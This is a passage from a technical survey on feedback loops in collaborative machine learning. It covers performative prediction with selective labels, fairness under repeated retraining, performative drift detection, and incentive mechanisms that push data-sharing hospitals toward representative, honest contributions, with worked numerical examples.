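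Knowing how many records the hospitals hold would help a little. If they share half of their records and a third of the shared ones are type 1, the true proportion of type 1 records must be between 1/6 (if every withheld record is type 0) and 2/3 (if every withheld record is type 1).

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a lender sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it accepts. A feature $x$ equals $-1$ for 90 per cent of applicants and $1$ for the rest, and all of them would repay. The model predicts repayment with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta x})$, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and some limit $B$. The model can't give both groups a high probability, so the best choice for the whole population is $\theta = 0$, which predicts 50 per cent for everyone.

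Any positive $\theta$ makes the lender accept only applicants with $x = 1$. They all repay, so the best fit to the observed data is $\theta = B$. After one round of retraining, the model is as far from the right answer as the range allows, although no applicant has changed. With $B = 5$, its average log loss is 0.007 on accepted applicants and 4.5 on all applicants. With $\theta = 0$, the loss would have been 0.69 on both.

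Their repair relies on the lender knowing the features of rejected applicants. If similar applicants have similar chances of repaying, data on accepted applicants limits what the rejected applicants' chances could be, and the lender can train for the worst case within those limits. Of the methods the researchers tried in a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants per round and 400 rounds, this one came closest to the model that a lender with complete repayment data would reach. A method that reused data from earlier rounds did almost no better than training on the latest accepted applicants.

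However, the lender has to know how quickly the chance of repayment can change between similar applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that the lender can't learn this from accepted applicants alone when a fixed threshold decides who is accepted. The organiser of a sharing loop has even less information, because it doesn't see the features of withheld records.

More data isn't a remedy either. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, treat a reacting sample and an unchanged population as a separate problem. Their example is a navigation company that shows new predictions only to drivers in San Francisco but wants to know how the model would do across the whole Bay Area. They bound how much worse the retrained model can be than the best model for the population. Part of the bound shrinks as the sample size $n$ grows, but another part is proportional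 to

$$\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^{1/p},$$

where at most $m$ records change in any round and $p \ge 1$ depends on how the theory measures distance between distributions. So for a given number of rounds, the bound goes to zero only if the fraction of records that react does.

German employment records illustrate a related bound. Of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs, 1,816 (3 per cent) had at least one recorded feature change within 14 days. With 95 per cent confidence, the bound allows the model's log loss on the population to exceed its training loss by up to 0.30. Sampling error accounts for 0.01 of this and the changed records for the other 0.29. A gap of 0.30 is large, given that guessing 50 per cent for everyone produces a log loss of 0.69, but the bound describes the worst case and the real difference could be much smaller.

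In the worst case, which Rodemann and colleagues call an empirical echo chamber, the sample confirms the predictions while the population does the opposite. Their guarantees are tightest for the first model, before anyone has reacted to it. But the guarantees require the first sample to be drawn at random from the population, and hospitals may select their data from the start.

### Groups that the average hides

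Even an average loss over the right population can hide a large loss for a small group. In a feedback loop, that group may also disappear from the data. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) study a service that retrains on data from its current users, who are more likely to leave if the model works badly for them.

In one example, two groups of users have true values of $-1$ and $1$, and the model estimates the mean with squared error. Each round, the same number of new users join from each group, and a fraction $e^{-\text{loss}}$ of existing users stay. When the groups are the same size, the estimate is zero and both groups have a loss of 1. This balance is unstable. If one group becomes slightly larger, the estimate moves towards that group's value, and the imbalance grows by about 10 per cent a round at first. The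 average loss among current users eventually falls towards zero, while the smaller group's loss rises towards 4.

The same thing happened in a simulated classification task. Both groups started with 1,000 users and similar accuracy, and a single classifier could serve both well. But random variation was enough to give one group an advantage, and in most runs the other rapidly lost accuracy after about 300 rounds.

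Their solution is distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the highest average loss over all distributions within some distance of the data. If the smallest group makes up at least a fraction $\alpha_{\min}$ of the data, a chi-squared distance of $(1/\alpha_{\min}-1)^2$ ensures that the robust loss is at least as high as any group's loss. The organiser doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. The method ignores records whose loss is below a threshold and gives extra weight to those far above it. It kept accuracy at about 80 per cent in the simulation.

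Hashimoto and colleagues also asked 1,000 crdworkers to retype tweets with the help of an autocomplete system.

For tweets in African-American English, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of people who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Scores for standard American English fell slightly. The long-term effects on user numbers come from a simulation based on these answers, because a live experiment would have cost too much.

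Robust training gives the correct model in the worked example, $\theta = 0.5$, only by coincidence. The two types have equal losses at that value, so the robust model would still be 0.5 if 30 per cent of patients were type 1. The method protects the worst-off group and doesn't estimate how common each group is. It also can't protect a group that is missing from the data, and it can treat corrupted records as a neglected minority.

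Jin, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* that ordinary retraining can settle at a stable point where a group has been eliminated or where groups have very different losses. They also argue that repeated robust optimisation may never settle. In their example, two groups have values of 1 and $-1$, the first group's share is $\tfrac12(1+\theta)$, and the model alternates between 0.2 and $-0.2$.

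That example is less damaging than it looks. The alternation arises because each round picks the worst-case mix using the previous model, then fits a new model to that mix. If the organiser instead minimised the worst-case loss directly, as the definition of robust optimisation requires, the model would go to zero in the first round and stay there.

Jin and colleagues propose adding a penalty to the ordinary loss, such as

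$$\rho\sum_g p_g L_g^2,$$

where $p_g$ is group $g$'s share of the data, $L_g$ is its average loss and $\rho$ sets the strength. They prove that retraining with this penalty converges if the data reacts weakly enough. In the worked example, it moves the stable point from 0.33 to about 0.40 at $\rho = 1$ and 0.44 at $\rho = 5$. However strong the penalty, the model never gets past about 0.46. The penalty reduces the difference between the groups' losses, but it still takes their shares from the skewed pool.

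A system can also treat groups equally in each round and still fail. Chen, Li and Zhang (2023), in *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models*, note that every group could shrink to nothing at the same rate without any disparity between groups. They therefore choose the whole sequence of models with the aim of full participation from every group in the long run. This requires a model of how users respond, which they have to approximate.

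### When several learners specialise

Participants may be able to choose between several learners. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) study groups of users who move towards whichever service works best for them, while each service retrains on its current users. They prove that the total risk, averaged over all users and the services they use, never rises. Apart from some fragile exceptions, each group uses a single service in the stable outcomes.

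The process can stop at a poor local optimum, where total risk is much higher than it could be. Suppose three groups make up 45, 45 and 10 per cent of users, their ideal models are 0, 1 and 6, and loss is the squared distance from the ideal. With two learners, the best arrangement is one model at 0.5 for the two large groups and another at 6 for the small one, which gives a total risk of 0.225. But if one learner serves only the first group and the other serves the remaining two, their models settle at 0 and 1.91. No group can reduce its loss by switching, yet the total risk is 2.05, about nine times as high, and the small group's loss is 16.7.

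The first learner in that arrangement measures a loss of zero on its own users, but its model would have a loss of 4.05 across all three groups. So a specialised learner can have a perfect score and a poor general model. Whether this matters depends on who will use the model. If everyone can choose their learner, even the poor arrangement beats a single shared model, whose best possible risk is 2.95. If a hospital network has to use one learner's model for all its patients, specialisation is a serious problem.

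Dean and colleagues also ran a simulation with Californian census data, in which three learners predicted commuting times for six racial groups. The groups ended up divided among the learners. Total risk fell throughout, although the risk for some groups rose at times. In another simulation, with 50 artificial groups, adding learners reduced total risk but left some groups worse off.

### Can the organiser detect the loop?

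Many standard drift detectors respond to rising error, which a misleading loop may never produce. Even when a detector finds a change, it may not identify the cause. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) finds that no single measure is enough to characterise drift, and that predictive performance mixes the effects of drift and the model's own adaptation.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2025) introduces CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, a test specifically for drift that a model causes. The test temporarily replaces the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern that divides a feature into bands and assigns a class to each band. After a fixed number of records, called a trial, it swaps the classes. If predictions influence the data, records of a class should become more or less common in the bands where the pattern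 predicts that class. Drift from outside would follow the swaps only by coincidence.

The method compares the first and last records of each trial, usually 100 of each, then tests statistically whether the changes differ between correct and incorrect predictions. A typical run had 100,000 records and trials of 1,000. Longer trials made detection more likely because the feedback had more time to build up.

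When the data didn't react, the method still raised an alarm in 0 to 20 per cent of runs, depending on the settings. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this promising, but 20 per cent is high for a test with a significance threshold of 1 per cent. The method coped well with sudden outside changes unless they happened more often than the swaps. Gradual changes also caused little trouble in the experiments, though records that drift from one band to another during a trial could fool the method.

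There were no suitable real data sets with known feedback, so the experiments used three ordinary data sets with artificial feedback added. Detection was nearly perfect on data about drinking water and loans, except when the feedback was very weak. It failed completely on credit card fraud, where only 0.172 per cent of records belonged to the rarer class. DDM, a standard detector based on error rates, found nothing in any of the comparison experiments because the feedback could make the model more accurate. ADWIN, which looks for changes in the features, worked well when the deployed model caused drift, but it can't distinguish that drift from drift with an outside cause.

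CheckerBoard also has trouble detecting a loop that has settled. If the deployed model handles most of the records and has already brought the data to a stable state, there is little change left to detect. The organiser therefore has to run the test early or disturb the system again by deliberately making some wrong predictions. Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unethical in some settings, and medicine is an obvious one.

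A sharing loop would need a different version of the test, because hospitals react to a whole model rather than to individual predictions. In the worked example, the organiser could alternate between releasing 0.3 and 0.5. The share of type 1 in the pool would then move between 32 and 40 per cent, and about 560 records from each release would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. But each swap would take at least one round, so a run with 100 trials, like those in the paper, would take more than eight years of monthly sharing.

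Even a perfect detector would show only whether the pool reacts to the model. It would not show whether the pool matches the population, which is what the organiser cares about. The table compares three ways hospitals might share when half of all patients are type 1.

| Type 1 in the next pool | Where retraining settles | Is the model right? | Does the pool react? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2 + 0.4\theta$ | 1/3 | No | Yes |
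| $0.3 + 0.4\theta$ | 1/2 | Yes | Yes |
| Always 1/3 | 1/3 | No | No |

The detector would flag the first two cases in the same way, although only the first leads to a wrong model. It would not flag the third case, where the model is just as wrong as in the first.

The same limit applies to methods that try to make a classifier resist the drift it causes. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) proposes a network that relies on features common to the original data and the data its predictions have altered. That could make a model more stable from round to round, but if the hospitals' first pool was already skewed, the model would stay close to the wrong answer.

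## How can an organiser get representative data?

An organiser that sees only the shared data can't tell whether it matches the population, so correcting the mix requires information from outside that data. Each possible intervention acts on a different part of the feedback loop and requires the organiser to know something different.

| Link in the loop | Intervention | What the organiser must know |
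|---|---|---|
| Population to test data | Reference sample | How to reach a random set of the cases the model is for |
| Hospital's records to pool | Minimum selection probability | Which kinds of record exist, and the probabilities each hospital used |
| Contribution to reward | Reward for amount | What a record costs, and how accuracy grows with data |
| Contribution to reward | Reward for kind | Costs, the target mix, and what each hospital can collect |
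| Contribution to reward | Reward for honesty | Costs, how much the data varies, and that the other hospitals are honest |
| Pool to next model | Slower updates | Roughly how strongly the pool reacts |

### A reference sample

A reference sample is a set of cases that the organiser picks at random from the population, so no sharing policy affects which cases it includes. Hospitals can still supply the records. For example, the organiser could pick patient numbers at random from each hospital's full list and require those records by contract.

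In the earlier example, retraining settled on 1/3 although half of all patients were type 1. Suppose the organiser wants to tell these two values apart, with a 5 per cent chance of error whichever is true. It needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\left(\sqrt{\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23}+\sqrt{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12}\right)}{\tfrac12-\tfrac13}\right)^2 \approx 92$$

cases, where 1.645 is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5 per cent of the time. With 100 cases, it could conclude that the share is one half if at least 42 are type 1, and it would be wrong about 4.4 per cent of the time in either direction. An error rate of 1 per cent takes about 184 cases.

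That is far fewer than the 560 records per release it took to detect whether the same pool reacts at all. Smaller errors take more data to find, though. Telling 45 per cent from 50 per cent takes about 1,080 cases. For a rare disease, telling 0.5 per cent from 1 per cent takes about 3,100, even though the lower estimate misses half the patients.

Missing records can make the sample unrepresentative. If the organiser requests 100 records and receives 80, of which 40 are type 1, type 1's share of all 100 could be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent.

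Adding the reference cases to the training data has little effect. If they make up a tenth of the data, the stable point moves only from 0.33 to 0.36. Using them to weight the pool's records works better, because the small reference sample then sets the proportion of each type while the large pool still supplies the detail. If type 1 makes up a third of the pool and half of the reference sample, the organiser would count each type-1 record 1.5 times and each type-0 record 0.75 times.

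Weighting works only if the shared records of each type are typical of that type. If hospitals share only mild type-1 cases, the weights will make those mild cases count for more. The organiser would have to weight mild and severe cases separately and would need enough reference cases of each.

### A floor under every selection probability

Weighting can't make up for a kind of record the organiser never receives, so the organiser also needs a minimum selection probability. For active learning, Farquhar and colleagues suggest making a small fraction $\epsilon$ of choices uniformly at random. Applied here, that rule would give each of $K$ partitions at least an $\epsilon/K$ chance of being selected.

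A floor works better with more hospitals. Suppose the floor is 5 per cent and every hospital's chance of sharing type 1 has fallen to that level. With three hospitals choosing independently, there is an 86 per cent chance that no type-1 data arrives in a given month and a 16 per cent chance that none arrives all year. With 20 hospitals, the monthly chance is 36 per cent and the yearly chance is practically zero.

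If the organiser also knows the selection probabilities, inverse-probability weighting can break the loop. The weighted data has the same expected mix whatever the hospitals' policies are, so a new model can change the policies without changing what the next model learns on average. Without weights, the floor only weakens the reaction. In the one-number example at $k = 8$, the floor would have to be above 25 per cent for each type for the convergence theorem to apply.

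This method is vulnerable because hospitals report their own probabilities. If a hospital reports a 20 per cent chance of sending type 1 when the true figure is 5 per cent, its type-1 records get a weight of 5 instead of 20. The organiser would be slow to notice, since even an honest hospital with a 20 per cent chance would send no type 1 in 7 per cent of years.

As a safeguard, the organiser could supply the random number behind each choice after the hospital has committed to its policy. It could then check that the hospital sent the partition corresponding to that number, but not whether the hospital had sorted its records into the partitions correctly.

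### Rewards for amount

Most incentive schemes are designed to increase the amount of data rather than make it representative. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that if everyone receives the full model regardless of contribution, only the participant with the lowest costs collects any data, and it collects no more than it would have alone. Their remedy, accuracy shaping, gives better models to participants who contribute more.

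Suppose ten firms each consider the cost of collecting a record equal to 0.001 units of accuracy, and a model trained on $m$ records has an accuracy of $0.95 - 2/\sqrt{m}$. A firm working alone would collect 100 records, because the next one would add less than 0.001 to its model's accuracy. The model would have an accuracy of 0.75, giving the firm a net benefit of 0.65 after subtracting the cost of collection. If the ten firms shared everything unconditionally, they would still collect only 100 records in total.

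Under accuracy shaping, a firm that contributes up to 100 records gets a model no better than one it could have trained on its own. Each further record raises the model's accuracy by slightly more than 0.001, until the model is as accurate as the one trained on everyone's data. Every firm therefore contributes about 261 records, for a total of about 2,600, and gets a model with an accuracy of 0.91. The organiser never has to hand out a degraded model, because the threat of one is enough to make firms contribute.

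Each firm's net benefit after costs is still 0.65, so the whole gain from working together goes into a better model. This helps the model's users but gives the firms themselves hardly any reason to join.

The organiser must know or be able to verify each firm's cost per record. An appendix extends the scheme to hidden costs, though this leaves the organiser somewhat worse off. The scheme also treats all records as interchangeable, which could make the pool worse in a sharing loop. If type-1 records take longer to prepare, a hospital rewarded for each record will fill its quota with type-0 records.

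Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian (2026), in *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation*, let contributions change during training. In their method, IncentFedAvg, the server sends out the current model and everyone's current dataset size each round. Participant $i$ trains on a random subset of $N_i$ of its records and then updates that number:

$$N_i \leftarrow \Pi\left[N_i - \tilde\gamma\left(\frac{\partial c_i}{\partial N_i} - \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial N_i}\right)\right].$$

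Here $c_i$ is its cost, $a_i$ is its payoff, $\tilde\gamma$ is a step size and $\Pi$ keeps the result between a minimum and a maximum. A participant contributes more data as long as the next record is worth more than it costs. The server weights each participant's model by that participant's new dataset size.

If the game is strongly monotone, a condition that guarantees a single Nash equilibrium, the distance between the dataset sizes and that equilibrium shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. When the loss is convex, the model also approaches the lowest possible training loss. However, that loss weights each participant by its equilibrium contribution, so if the equilibrium underrepresents some patients, the method converges to the best model for an unrepresentative mix of patients.

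In the experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, contributions settled. But in one run with five participants, three ended up contributing their maximum and two contributed nothing, which left 46,000 of a possible 60,000 records. In another, where one participant's gain counted as a loss for the others, three of the five dropped out.

Maleki and colleagues stress that each participant chooses only the size of its dataset, so their game doesn't explicitly capture differences in how valuable the data's contents are. The payoff in most of their experiments depends on the mix of classes, but it can favour single-class data over balanced data. One more record adds $\sum_c q_{ic}^2$ to participant $i$'s payoff, where $q_{ic}$ is the fraction of its data in class $c$. This is 0.5 for a hospital with equal numbers of records from two classes and 1 for a hospital with records from only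 one. If contributing a record also subtracts 0.6 from the payoff, the balanced hospital will contribute as little as it can and the single-class hospital as much as it can.

### Rewards for kind

*Evaluating and Incentivizing Diverse Data Contributions in Collaborative Learning* (Huang, Karimireddy and Jordan, 2023) considers participants who choose which kinds of data to collect as well as how much. Its example is national cancer registries that pool data on rare cancers, where each registry cares mainly about its own population.

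The model is a linear regression. The measure of information is the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix. This measure grows as the estimates get more precise. For a model that estimates a separate average for each of two types, it equals $\log w_1 + \log w_0$, where $w_1$ and $w_0$ are the numbers of records of each type.

The organiser first works out how many records of each kind it wants from each participant. If participant $k$ falls short by a total of $S_k$ records, it gets a model that is only as good as one trained on a fraction

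$$\gamma_k = \exp\left(-\frac{c_k S_k}{r_k}\right)$$

of the data, where $c_k$ is its cost per record and $r_k$ is the number of independent quantities it wants to estimate. A surplus of one kind doesn't make up for a shortage of another.

For example, suppose a hospital must send 100 records of each type but sends 50 of type 1 and 150 of type 0. With $c_k = 0.01$ and $r_k = 2$, it gets a model as good as one trained on 78 per cent of the data, even though it sent the right total. The smaller training set deprives it of 0.5 units of information, which exactly cancels what it gained by withholding 50 type-1 records. It also loses whatever those records would have taught the model, and it is worse off for sending 50 extra type-0 records, which earned no credit. Huang and colleagues prove that meeting the target is the only equilibrium.

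This is much closer to what a sharing loop needs, but the most informative mix isn't necessarily representative. For a fixed total, $\log w_1 + \log w_0$ is highest when the two numbers are equal, even if only a tenth of patients are type 1. An equal split suits a model that makes a separate prediction for each type. An organiser that wants the average over all patients would still have to weight the data by population shares from a reference sample.

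The mechanism requires the organiser to know every participant's costs and what kinds of data each can collect. It also assumes that participants see only the final model, because otherwise a hospital could keep a better version from partway through training. The paper suggests encryption or secure hardware to prevent this. That would be harder in a sharing loop, where participants receive a model every round. The penalty depends on record counts, so a hospital could avoid it by inventing type-1 records.

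### A mechanism in which lying doesn't pay

Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation*, address invented data in a simple setting where everyone wants to estimate the same average. Suppose 25 hospitals want to estimate the average of a blood measurement. Individual values have a standard deviation of 10, and each measurement costs a hospital 0.01, in the same units as its squared error. A hospital working alone would take 100 measurements, for an expected squared error of 1 and a total collection cost of 1.

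If all 25 hospitals take 20 measurements and pool them, each has an error of 0.2 and a cost of 0.2. But a hospital that takes none still gets the other 480, so its error is 0.21 and its cost is zero. Requiring 20 measurements from everyone doesn't prevent this, since a hospital can make them up and then remove its fake numbers from the pooled average.

The mechanism works as follows:

1. A hospital submits its 20 measurements.
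2. The organiser picks 20 at random from the 480 that the other hospitals submitted.
3. It compares the two averages. If they differ by $d$, it adds random noise with variance $\alpha^2d^2$ to each of the other 460 measurements. The constant $\alpha$ is fixed in advance and is about 5.3 here.
4. The hospital receives the 20 clean measurements, the 460 noisy ones and the variance of the noise.
5. It averages these with its own data and gives the noisy values less weight.

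When a hospital takes fewer measurements, its average is less accurate and tends to differ more from the other hospitals' averages, so the hospital tends to get noisier data. The table shows the effect when the other 24 hospitals are honest.

| Measurements taken | Expected squared error | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
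| 40 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

The hospital does best with 20 measurements. Padding five real measurements with 15 invented ones wouldn't help, because the invented values can't bring the average closer to the truth. If it invented all 20, its average could be far from the truth. Only the 20 clean measurements would then be useful, and its error would be 5. Chen and colleagues prove that no other way of altering the data does better in the worst case over all possible true averages. The total of 0.74 is well above the 0.40 that everyone would have if they could trust one another, but far below the 2 that a hospital would face alone.

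The comparison in step 3 measures agreement, not accuracy. In another equilibrium in the paper, everyone adds the same constant to their data and subtracts it at the end. Similarly, if every hospital withheld type-1 patients to the same degree, their averages would agree and none would get much noise. The organiser could fix this by using a reference sample in step 2. But a hospital whose patients really are different would still get noisier data, even if it were honest.

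The 2023 mechanism also assumes that everyone has the same costs. *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (Clinton, Chen and colleagues, 2024) allows several quantities, each with costs that differ between participants, so a hospital can trade data it collects cheaply for data it can't easily get. The cheapest plan would have each quantity measured only by whoever can do so at the lowest cost. That is unfair to the low-cost hospital, which, with three participants and one quantity, would be about 15 per cent worse off than if it worked alone. The organiser would also have no other data to check that hospital's data against.

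Clinton and colleagues' mechanism therefore spreads the work more widely than the cheapest plan would, where possible, and then runs a similar cross-check. Honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, and no participant does worse than it would alone. Under favourable conditions, the total of errors and costs is at most 8 times that of the best plan acceptable to everyone. Otherwise, it is at most $\sqrt{m}$ times as large, where $m$ is the number of participants. They also prove that a factor of order $\sqrt{m}$ is unavoidable for some sets of costs. If a mechanism makes honesty the best choice whatever the others do, no participant can get its combined error and cost below half of what it would be alone. An organiser that wants large gains from collaboration therefore has to rely on most participants expecting the others to be honest.

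Costs in that scheme are public, but a hospital may know things about its data that the organiser doesn't. *Incentivizing Data Collaboration* (Alaei, Daei Naby and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each participant privately knows the quality of its data. In the best mechanism for this setting, a participant gets the estimate only if its reported quality is above a threshold specific to that participant, and it pays a price that depends on how relevant the others' data is to it. When participants can improve their data at a cost, each has more reason to do so if the others do too. This reduces free-riding but can produce several equilibria, including some in which participants make little effort.

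### How participants adapt to a reward

In a sharing loop, participants also learn from rewards, so they will tend to produce whatever the organiser measures. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, 2026) cites a finding that participants can increase rewards based on the Shapley value by splitting their data, which harms the shared model. Rewarding truthfulness and fairness together is also difficult. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) points out that when a participant's reward depends on what others contribute, the others' data can affect that participant's incentive to be truthful. The paper needs an extra assumption to preserve this incentive.

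Pejo's own experiments show how much participants' scores depend on the choice of measure. He scored participants by what they added to a model's accuracy, its equal treatment of groups, its tolerance of random noise and its resistance to deliberate attacks. The tasks used census records, photographs and film reviews. With 20 participants, the accuracy scores had almost no correlation with the others, and all 16 coefficients were between −0.1 and 0.1. With four participants, 11 of the 16 were outside that range. The strongest was −0.39, on photographs with unevenly distributed data, where participants who helped accuracy tended to weaken resistance to attack. Chance can easily change the rankings of only four participants, so the results from the larger groups are probably more reliable.

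Pejo concludes that rewarding accuracy alone could penalise participants who make the model more trustworthy. None of his four scores measures whether the data is representative, so an organiser that wants to reward this would need another score, based on a reference sample.

Even a reward for the right thing can be too strong. Take the hospitals that send a type-1 share of $0.2 + 0.4\theta$, and suppose the organiser knows from a reference sample that the true share is 0.5. It offers a bonus for type 1 that grows with the model's shortfall, which changes the share to

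$$s(\theta) = 0.2 + 0.4\,\theta + g\,(0.5-\theta),$$

where $g$ is the strength of the bonus. At $g = 1$, retraining settles at 0.44 instead of 0.33. A stronger bonus moves it closer to 0.5, but from $g = 1.4$ the hospitals overcorrect and the loop cycles.

The bonus can't remove the whole error because it disappears when the error does. The organiser could instead keep a running bonus and raise it each round by $h$ times the current shortfall. The loop can then settle only at 0.5, and it will settle there from nearby starting points if $h$ is between 0 and 0.6. This again works only if the organiser knows the target.

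### Slower updates

Smaller training steps, or damping, stopped the cycle for the overcorrecting hospitals at $k = -8$, but they can't correct a bias. If full retraining turns a model $\theta$ into $G(\theta)$, and each damped update covers a fraction $\eta$ of that change, a resting point $\theta^*$ satisfies

$$\theta^* = (1-\eta)\,\theta^* + \eta\,G(\theta^*) \iff \theta^* = G(\theta^*).$$

The step size cancels, so a loop that settles at 1/3 with full retraining will still settle at 1/3, only later.

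Damping can still help indirectly by making a stronger correction safe. With full retraining, a bonus of $g = 3$ would make the loop cycle, but with $\eta = 0.25$ it converges to 0.47. The bonus moves the stable point towards the truth, and the smaller steps let the model reach it.
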